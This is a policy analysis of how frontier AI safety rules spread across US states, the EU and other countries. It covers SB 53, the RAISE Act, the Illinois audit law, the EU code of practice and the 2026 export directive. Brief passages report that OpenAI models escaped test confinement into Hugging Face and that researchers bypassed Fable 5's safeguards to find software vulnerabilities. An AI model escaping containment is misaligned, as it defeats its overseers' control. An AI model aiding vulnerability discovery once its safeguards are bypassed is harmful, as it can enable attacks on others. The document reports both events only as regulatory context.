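**Developers' wish for one set of duties** probably influenced that choice. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a clash between the technology industry and sponsors who wanted stronger rules. A developer that already complies with California's SB 53 can post the same framework for New York at almost no extra cost, whereas the original RAISE Act would have required a separate audit and decision about each release. One sponsor, Alex Bores, said that some in the industry had presented SB 53 as the ceiling for AI safety law.

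The appeal of uniform duties explains why the laws are similar better than why the states passed them. Companies facing a law in New York would rather it matched California's, but most would presumably prefer no second law at all. If uniform duties were enough to get a bill passed, Massachusetts should have been among the first to act. Illinois also adopted an audit requirement that gives developers an extra duty in that state alone.

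**Obligations close to existing practice** made the text easier to accept. SB 53 notes that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concludes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. In Rogers's terms, the law was compatible with what companies did and fairly simple to apply. None of the three states kept the parts that went furthest beyond company practice, such as the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases.

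Michigan's stricter bill fits this pattern, but Massachusetts again does not. The law is also stricter than it might seem, because a company can now be fined for breaking its own published framework, whereas breaking a voluntary promise risks only embarrassment. This could matter a good deal, since CSIS cites a rating by the non-profit SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34% for risk management maturity. But a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. In May 2026, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors introduced a bill that would have the state set minimum standards for frameworks, and LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows it still in committee.

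**Shared advisers** spread ideas among the states and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, supported SB 1047, reviewed a draft of the California report and chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of another EU working group. According to CSIS, state lawmakers also coordinated their bills, and many of the same campaign groups and companies took part everywhere. These contacts help explain why legislators had the same ideas and drafts, but not why only some states acted, since legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts could get the same advice.

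**Party control** matches the outcome in most of the states. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states that passed the law, and DellaVigna and Kim found that party control had become the strongest predictor of which states adopt the same policies. Of the states that did not pass it, Michigan had a divided government, but Democrats also controlled Massachusetts. Support for the bills does not divide neatly by party either. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, California's bill had only Democratic sponsors and passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8, whereas LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classes the Illinois bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. A Republican introduced the Michigan bill. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also supports compulsory transparency as the right starting point.

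Massachusetts is the most informative case. It had the Californian text, the same party in power and access to the same advisers, and its bill would require little of companies, yet the bill is still pending. Massachusetts may yet pass it, but the delay suggests that an acceptable text is not enough without legislators or a governor who make it a priority. New York had such legislators before it had the text. With only three adopters, we cannot say how much each of these causes contributed.

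### Shared people or European influence

CSIS compared nine frameworks to see how far governments and companies agree on frontier AI:

- Six state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills.
- The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act.
- The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that leading AI companies made in May 2024.
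- A proposal by the developer Anthropic for a transparency law, which it offered to legislators while the state bills were under discussion.

Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The nine differ much more in which models and risks they cover. The EU's stricter duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and EU officials can also designate smaller models. The EU code covers risks to society such as large-scale manipulation, which none of the state bills cover.

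The two texts closest to industry, Anthropic's proposal and the Seoul commitments, were the least demanding overall. Anthropic's proposal has no provisions on protecting models from theft. The Seoul commitments do go further than the state laws in one respect, because companies promised to withhold any model whose risks were unacceptable. New York's legislators tried to make that promise binding but lost that provision, along with others.

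CSIS argues that the frameworks resemble one another because the same people and organisations worked on them at the same time, and that a Brussels Effect is unlikely to be the cause. The history of the computing threshold supports this. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same number, as did the three state laws that followed. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold directly to the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the number no longer had any legal force when the states copied it. If they had been following the EU, they would more likely have chosen its threshold of 10^25.

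The threshold is only one clause, and CSIS's broader argument is harder to test. Shared committee membership shows that ideas could have travelled, but not in which direction. An adviser who worked on the EU code could have brought European ideas to California, which would be indirect European influence. The close match between the wording of the New York and Illinois laws and California's is the strongest evidence against direct copying from Europe.

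One Illinois bill did rely on EU law. *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would have protected developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers could have met the publishing requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security rules. The law Illinois enacted instead has no such liability shield.

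In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026), a research professor at George Washington University, argues that the three state laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the EU AI Act. He thinks both systems resemble product safety law, which defines the product and who is responsible for it, requires a check before sale and makes companies report accidents.

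Dunne mainly has in mind a federal bill drafted in June 2026, and his comparison fits that bill better than it fits the state laws. None of the three states requires a model to pass a safety check before release, and the Illinois auditor examines whether a company complies with the law, not whether a particular model is safe. Dunne also concedes that the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, which cover frontier models, do not fit the pattern of product regulation. He describes a resemblance without explaining what caused it, so he and CSIS could both be right.

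Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as he believes global companies did with GDPR. But Frankenreiter found that most websites gave their stronger GDPR protections only to Europeans, which is a reason to doubt his prediction. The prediction is more plausible for published frameworks, which a company cannot easily show only to Illinois residents, than for incident reports and audits, which can more easily remain local.

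### Federal pressure and federal bills

In 2025, before any of the three laws existed, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a larger bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override such laws.

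According to Dunne, the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow AI legislation, though it may have mattered less in Colorado, which had already postponed its main AI law in August 2025. The order did not stop the frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it, and Illinois acted seven months later. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the California and New York laws could still be prime targets for a federal challenge.

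Federal opposition may even have given governors a reason to act. Hochul contrasted her state with a federal government that she said did not care about protecting people from AI. Pritzker told reporters, according to the Daily Herald, that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". A common state standard let Democratic governors both fill the gap and oppose Trump, though such statements are weak evidence of their motives.

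Members of Congress began to borrow from the states. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that CSIS describes as built on the same core elements as the state laws. It added independent audits and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covered transparency, audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk. One of its aims was to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

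The federal proposals have since moved well beyond the states' approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious bills before Congress in early December 2026, none of which has become law:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.
- The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
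- The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had published an outline in November, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, a power no state had given its regulator. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could probably keep its audit requirement if one of them passed. The White House has also moved towards the Illinois position. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

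## Whether access to the European market will spread frontier AI rules

The EU legislated on frontier AI more than a year before California did. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and binds any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. In a 2024 statement that Crum quotes, the Council of the EU said the Act "can set a global standard". Because companies must follow the Act's rules for frontier models to access the EU market, Bradford's account suggests that they might first follow those rules worldwide and then ask their own governments to enact them.

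### What the EU requires of developers

The Act regulates AI systems according to their use, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of these models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

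Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception. Providers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from hackers and thieves, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay.

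A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. According to the think tank interface, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer following the chapter writes a safety framework, evaluates each model before release, documents the results in a Model Report and reports incidents by deadlines that depend on their severity, according to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026).

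Developers can choose whether to sign the code. The European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance and promises signatories less paperwork. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance some other way. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. But the code has limited legal weight. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only official technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and none yet exists for general-purpose models.

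The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

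The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in September 2026 that many of the issues most important to providers were still unclear.

The EU has postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The new dates do not affect the duties on frontier developers.

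### Market size, capacity, strictness and targets

Few developers would give up the EU market, which has 450 million consumers. The fines also depend on worldwide sales. A developer with $20 billion in revenue, $4 billion of it from the EU, would risk a fine of up to $600 million, or 15% of its European revenue.

Politics could weaken this threat. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues summarise, argues that European technology rules used to spread partly because few politicians paid attention to them. The US government now treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter, and Leicht thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. If developers expect the US government to stop the EU from fining them, the size of the European market gives them less reason to comply.

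The Commission has broad powers but few people to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be confined to a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company's blog post. The AI Office can buy some of the expertise it lacks, and has hired the evaluator METR to help assess the risk of losing control of a model. It doesn't have to repeat every test a developer has run, but it needs staff who can tell a thorough report from a poor one.

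European rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than California's. They also require a developer to test its model, whereas California only holds the developer to its own published plan. But Schwab and colleagues note that Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not require an outside evaluator, while Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028.

Large developers had safety frameworks before the EU imposed its duties, so when a developer runs the same tests everywhere, we can't assume that the strictness of European law is the reason.

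The Act is fairly hard to avoid by relocating, because its duties apply to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer has its data centres or headquarters. However, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) points out that customers' reactions also matter. If compliance made a model so much worse or more expensive that Europeans stopped buying it, the developer would have less reason to comply to stay in the EU market.

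### Does the model change, or only the documents?

Most of the disagreement about whether Europe's frontier AI rules will spread is over divisibility, or how cheaply a company can treat Europe differently from other markets. Christoph argued in April 2026 that AI compliance is easier to divide than GDPR compliance was. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, companies rebuilt their data systems for GDPR and then had no economic reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the risk assessments and other documents that come with it. Most of the cost is in building the model, so a second set of documents adds little.

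Suppose a developer spends $10 million on the tests and reports that the EU requires, and a regulator in another country asks for the same reports. Another copy costs nothing to make, but the developer's lawyers put the added risk of lawsuits and leaked secrets at $2 million. A short summary written for that country would cost $200,000 and carry almost no risk, so the developer sends the summary. In Frankenreiter's inequality, keeping two versions costs so little that even a modest cost of extending the full version is greater.

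People in the second country still get a model that has been through the European tests. But their regulator doesn't see the results and has no legal power to object if the developer stops testing.

M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety in Africa, took the opposite view in October 2025, arguing that companies that sign the code would in effect follow it worldwide. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not to the products built on it, and Iradukunda argued that customising a model for each market is expensive.

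Now suppose the tests show that the developer's model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, and the developer pays to retrain it to refuse. Keeping the old version for the rest of the world would then cost another $30 million a year for separate testing, updates and computing capacity. The new version also refuses some harmless questions from biologists, which costs $10 million a year in lost sales outside Europe, so selling only the new version is still cheaper. If the lost sales were $50 million a year, the developer would save money by keeping both versions, though it might not want to explain why it was still selling the more dangerous one.

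The two positions are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. He accepts that the EU may eventually require changes to the models themselves, and thinks it could then shape what developers do if it specifies the changes early enough. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the code already works this way, and the answer probably varies by duty:

| Duty | Could a developer limit it to Europe? |
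|---|---|
| Sending reports to the regulator | Yes, cheaply |
| Testing the model | Not if it sells the same model everywhere |
| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | Often, because filters can run separately from the model |
| Retraining the model to be safer | Only by maintaining a second version |
| Protecting the model from theft | Hardly, because a thief could take a copy from any country |

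Filters are a problem for Iradukunda's argument because a developer that reduces a risk by checking users' requests before they reach the model can turn that check on for European customers alone. Two developers could therefore satisfy the same European rule with very different effects on the rest of the world, depending on whether they retrained the model or added a filter.

The available evidence supports Christoph on documents, but there is little evidence about models. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected privacy documents from eleven AI developers and found different versions for different jurisdictions, including a separate European privacy policy from OpenAI. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, says that some American companies responded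 to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services, but predicts that many companies will find separate systems of AI governance too complex and risky.

In his February article, Christoph also suggested how the documents could spread. He proposed that the AI Office require a standard summary of each evaluation, stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had and which methods they used. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then rely on the summary instead of ordering new tests, even if its country had not copied the EU's law. Without a common format, a developer might have to prepare five different packages. Christoph expects the summaries to appeal most to countries that import AI, since those hoping to build their own industry may prefer to develop their own evaluators.

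### Releasing later in Europe, or not at all

A developer can also sell a model elsewhere before selling it in the EU. Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a month worldwide, including $40 million in the EU, and the European tests and report take two months longer than the developer's usual preparations. Delaying the model everywhere would cost $400 million in sales, while delaying it only in the EU would cost $80 million. The developer therefore has a strong reason to delay only the EU release, unless the tests are likely to reveal a problem that would force a worldwide recall.

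In that case, the requirement to test *before* release would not spread, even if the developer later made the same changes to the model everywhere. For two months, people outside Europe would use a model that had not been through the European tests.

Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe before. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a model that could process images as well as text. Both cases mainly concerned data protection, so they show that developers are willing to delay but not that the AI Act gives them enough reason to do so. Competition limits how long they can wait, because European customers may sign up with a rival and stay there. A developer can also avoid the delay by starting the work needed for a European release earlier.

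### What the 2022 forecast got right

In August 2022, while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tried to predict its influence. They tentatively concluded that other governments would copy parts of it and that companies would follow parts of it outside the EU. They thought large American firms were particularly likely to do so with high-risk systems such as medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology. They expected less effect on credit scoring and government systems, whose markets tend to be regional.

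The proposal did not yet contain specific duties for general-purpose models, which the two authors called foundation models. They noted that legislators might add such duties, as later happened. They also noted that, even without these duties, developers might want products built on their models to satisfy EU rules by default.

Siegmann and Anderljung identified four ways in which foreign laws might come to resemble the Act. Governments might think it a good law, the EU might promote it through international bodies, adopting it might be cheaper where companies had already adapted to it, or the EU might reward adoption through trade rules. They thought copying particularly likely among countries that trade heavily with the EU, and more likely in China than in the United States. They also saw a significant chance that the high-risk rules would become an international gold standard.

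Nobody can yet judge the main prediction about companies, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules it depends on. The best-known evidence on companies so far is a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 firms worldwide. According to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, the study's main finding is that 47% of the firms citing the Act in their public disclosures are headquartered outside the EU.

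Only 13% of the firms had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, or about 205 firms, cited the Act. About 96 of the 205 were based outside the EU, which is 3% of the whole sample. Roughly a third of the 96 were American.

Hajdari writes that these foreign firms are not legally obliged to follow the Act, but many probably are, since it covers companies whose AI is used in the EU even if they have no office there. The study shows that companies outside Europe are paying attention to the Act, but citing a law doesn't mean complying with it, let alone applying it to customers in other countries. According to Hajdari, the study also found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI had voluntarily aligned with elements of the Code of Practice to keep their access to the European market. To find out whether these companies extend the Code's protections to everyone, researchers would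 have to compare what developers do inside and outside the EU, as Frankenreiter did for privacy policies.

The forecast about foreign law has been less accurate. Few governments have copied the Act, and its high-risk rules have not become a gold standard. Siegmann and Anderljung were right that the United States would not soon pass a stricter federal law. They also mentioned that Californian AI rules might influence federal law, and those rules did influence the draft federal bill of June 2026.

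Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also written while the Act was a proposal, was more cautious, predicting that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive international standard. It expected manufacturers of physical products to follow the Act widely, but thought many software developers would apply it only in the EU, because changing code is easier than changing a production line. Christoph made a similar argument several years later.

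### What other governments have enacted

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Of the 382 provisions they found, 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU accounted for 26 of those 85 and Brazil for 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

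Other countries have mostly taken up the Act's approach to high-risk systems, not its approach to general-purpose models. Only the EU and South Korea attach duties to a property of the model, while other jurisdictions base them on how people use AI or who uses it. This suggests that the Act's rules for frontier developers have been harder to export, though other governments have also had longer to study the risk categories, which were in the first proposal in 2021.

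Schwab and colleagues drew their categories partly from the AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete by comparison. They also chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of the world. Even so, only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty in force that required providers to report serious AI incidents, although California, New York and Illinois all require such reports.

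Five countries often come up in discussions of the Act's influence:

| Country | Main rules | Similarity to the EU Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Framework act, in force since January 2026 | Risk management for models above a computing threshold | Higher threshold and very low fines |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Sorts AI systems by risk | Duties depend mainly on use |
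| Brazil | Rules for courts and elections; general bill pending | The bill sorts systems by risk | The general bill is not yet law |
| Peru | Law of 2023 and regulation of 2025 | Sorts uses by risk | No frontier model duties |
| Japan | Act promoting AI, passed in 2025 | Very little | No penalties |

South Korea has come closest to copying the EU's rules for frontier models. Its act requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system trained with more than a set amount of computing, and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. But the government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure used in the United States, and the rule covers only models that are also state of the art and pose a severe risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but fall outside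 the Korean rule.

The penalties differ much more. CEPA reports that Korea caps fines at 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU's maximum for a developer with €20 billion in revenue would be €600 million, more than 28,000 times as much. Governments that copied GDPR also often set lower fines.

Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Korea requires evaluation. They state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but in their findings they count Article 30 of the Korean act as one. Under that article, companies should try to have high-impact AI checked or certified before they provide it. CEPA describes outside certification as optional, so the abstract is closer to how the rule works.

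Brazil's general AI bill would place binding duties on developers. The Senate approved it in December 2024, but it was still in committee in the lower house when Schwab and colleagues finished their survey in July 2026. The binding rules they found in Brazil cover crime, elections and the courts' own use of AI. One requires officials to report within 72 hours any serious incident involving generative AI in the courts, which shows that Brazil can impose detailed duties where an existing institution has the authority.

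Peru passed its first AI law in July 2023, before the EU had finished its own, so anything that law borrowed from the EU must have come from the proposal. CEPA counts two Peruvian laws that resemble the EU's approach but cites analysts who doubt that Peru can enforce them. Schwab and colleagues found only prohibitions in a Peruvian criminal statute, and nothing on assessing or evaluating models.

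Vietnam, which was not among the twenty jurisdictions, passed its AI law in December 2025. The law's categories resemble the EU's, but that does not show that the European market was the reason. Vietnam also wants to develop its own AI industry, and the law includes measures to support it.

Counting binding provisions understates the pressure on companies in Japan. The country's 2025 act calls for companies to cooperate with government policy but has no penalties. Yet a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The government's guideline for buying generative AI also requires testing, so companies that want public contracts have to comply. This pressure comes from Japanese institutions and government purchasing, not from a copied European law.

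Some attempts to copy the Act more fully have failed or stalled. Canada's AI bill lapsed when Parliament ended its session in January 2025. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted said that the Chilean government's revised bill followed the EU Act closely, and that universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

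CEPA gives several reasons for the Act's limited appeal. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo considers it too complex to copy easily, because it combines product safety checks, tests for effects on fundamental rights and voluntary codes. The EU also acted before international bodies had settled on an approach, and companies would have to bear much of the cost before selling anything. These reasons fit Rogers's list of attributes, since the Act is complex and hard to try on a small scale, and it has few visible results so far. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that many countries are also moving away from hard regulation of AI, which would have made even a simpler text harder to pass.

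### Why a country without a frontier developer may gain little from a copy

A country without a frontier developer has no exporter that already follows the EU's rules and might lobby for them at home. Its AI companies mostly build products on foreign models, and they may worry more about losing access to those models than about competitors with lower standards.

Copying the EU's rules might also add little protection. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, Chileans benefit from any safety fix it makes for Europe, whether or not Chile has a law. To enforce such a law, the Chilean government would have to hire specialists to check reports that European officials had already read. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Switzerland, which has passed no general AI law, relies on the EU Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. Because the Act binds foreign developers directly, other governments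 have less need to copy it.

A small country also has less power over a developer. Suppose it accounts for 1% of the model's sales in the earlier example, or $24 million a year. If its rules added $30 million a year in costs, the developer would lose money by staying. Complying would cost much less if the rules matched the EU's exactly and the government accepted the same reports, but then the law would add little to what the EU already does.

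Governments in this position have mostly regulated the organisations they can already reach, such as banks, online platforms and public agencies. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, 90 prohibitions concerned a use of AI and only 24 concerned what a system can do. Leicht thinks such countries should concentrate on this kind of regulation. It leaves a gap, because a bank regulator can make a bank stop using a dangerous model but cannot make the developer repair it.

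Relying on the EU also carries risks, because European officials may overlook failures that appear mainly in other languages, and a developer can release a model elsewhere before finishing the European tests. Iradukunda suggests that a government could take a less demanding step than copying the law by recording serious incidents under the code's categories and sharing the records with the AI Office, which can demand information from the developer or restrict the model. But the EU would still decide what to investigate, and Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda.

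New York and Illinois are partial exceptions to this reasoning. They copied California's law even though most of the leading frontier developers are based in California. Both states could sue those companies in American courts, and a developer would find it much harder to withdraw a model from Illinois than from a small foreign market.

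## Whether recognition, peer review or model texts could spread frontier AI rules

Adequacy decisions, the FATF grey list and UNCITRAL's model laws each gave governments a reason to legislate or a text to work from, regardless of what firms had already done. Governments could try the same methods for frontier AI, but so far they have put only parts of them in place. The clauses closest to recognition reward developers rather than foreign governments.

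### Laws that accept another government's rules

California's SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard designated by the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer must declare that it will follow the federal standard, and breaking that standard then also breaks California law. Since a guidance document can qualify, California could make a voluntary federal standard enforceable against any developer that chose to rely on it.

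New York copied the clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but added that a developer using the federal route must send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal officials.

Illinois offers developers broader relief from state duties but sets a stricter condition for the federal rule. Under the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that follows a designated federal rule can satisfy the whole act, not only the reporting duty. But the rule must also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed law contains such a clause. A developer that wants one set of duties therefore has some reason to support a federal law with equally strict audits, because a weaker law would leave the Illinois audit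 requirement in place.

None of the three states can designate a foreign law. Even if they could, the EU's rules might not qualify in all three. CSIS lists the reporting deadlines in the EU's code of practice as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A report of a death filed at the EU deadline would meet California's ordinary 15-day limit but miss the New York and Illinois deadlines by a week.

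The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which Illinois did not enact, would have given developers credit for following the EU's safety and security requirements or another state's "substantially similar" framework. Any developer that followed those rules would have benefited, wherever it was based, so the EU would have gained no advantage for its own companies over American ones.

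Article 54 of the EU AI Act, one of two provisions in the Act that might look like recognition, requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the required documents exist, keeps copies and answers the AI Office's questions. The company arranges this itself, whatever the law in its own country, as it would with an "only representative" under REACH.

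Article 39 of the AI Act lets testing bodies in other countries certify products for the EU market if their government has an agreement with the EU. That government need not copy the Act. Under most such agreements, an Australian laboratory, for example, tests products against European rules while Australian rules stay the same. The certificates are also for high-risk systems, and general-purpose models do not need them, so Article 39 gives no government a reason to regulate frontier developers.

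The EU has occasionally gone further for other products. Under an agreement in force since 2013, it accepts Israeli certificates on the manufacture of medicines because Israel aligned its rules with the EU's. A similar agreement on frontier AI could let a developer submit one safety report to its home regulator, and the AI Office would accept that report. Avoiding a second review might be valuable if reviews delay releases.

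Few governments would gain much from it, though. Medicines come from many countries, but only a handful of countries have a company that trains frontier models. A government without one would be passing a law to save work for other countries' companies. Many more governments want their citizens and businesses to have access to the best models, which only the countries that host the developers can offer.

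### The American export directive of June 2026

The United States briefly showed that it could cut off that access. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut the models down for everyone because it had no quick way to check users' nationality.

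The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not think this justified withdrawing a model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, could find the same vulnerabilities.

The restrictions lasted eighteen days. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos, and on 30 June the department withdrew all the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about misuse. In a notice quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the withdrawal on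 a new assessment of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. He did not mention other countries' safety laws. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

A foreign government could not have ended the restrictions by passing a law, and it would hardly have known what to put in one. The US government never published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this kind to companies that export chip technology to China, but had never used one so broadly. FATF, by contrast, gives each listed country a public list of reforms and time to complete them.

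The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with staff in Canada, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. Because the controls ended so soon, the courts may never settle the question.

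### Could access to models depend on safety law?

The United States came closer to a recognition condition with AI chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that capped how many advanced chips most countries could import. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with America's. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed.

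The current chip rules also treat countries differently but don't offer them such a bargain. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the United States began requiring licences in November 2026 for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, again citing diversion. Malaysia was included even though it had introduced its own permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. Many companies with American headquarters are exempt, so an exempt American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a US licence, whatever Malaysian law requires.

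A country that hosts AI developers could in principle apply the EU's approach to personal data to AI models. It would publish a standard, assess other countries against it and allow full access to the models in countries that met it. Users elsewhere would get a weaker model, or one with more filters.

However, such a condition would probably spread a different kind of law. The EU wants foreign countries to copy its data protection rules because Europeans' data can be misused wherever it is sent. A country that exports AI models worries that foreign users will misuse a model or that thieves will copy it from a poorly secured foreign data centre. It would want other countries to check customers' identities, secure their data centres and prosecute hackers. A law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks would do little to prevent misuse or theft in a country with no developers. The United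 States also has no federal frontier AI law yet, so it would be asking other governments to enact something it had not enacted itself.

The pressure on foreign governments would depend on how good their companies' alternatives were. Suppose businesses in one country gain $500 million a year from the best American model, and the best alternative would give them 90% of that. Losing access would cost $50 million a year, so the government would have reason to pass a law that costs $20 million. If the alternative gave them 97%, the loss would be $15 million and the government would do better to refuse. Anthropic's finding about Kimi suggests that the alternatives are already good enough for at least some tasks.

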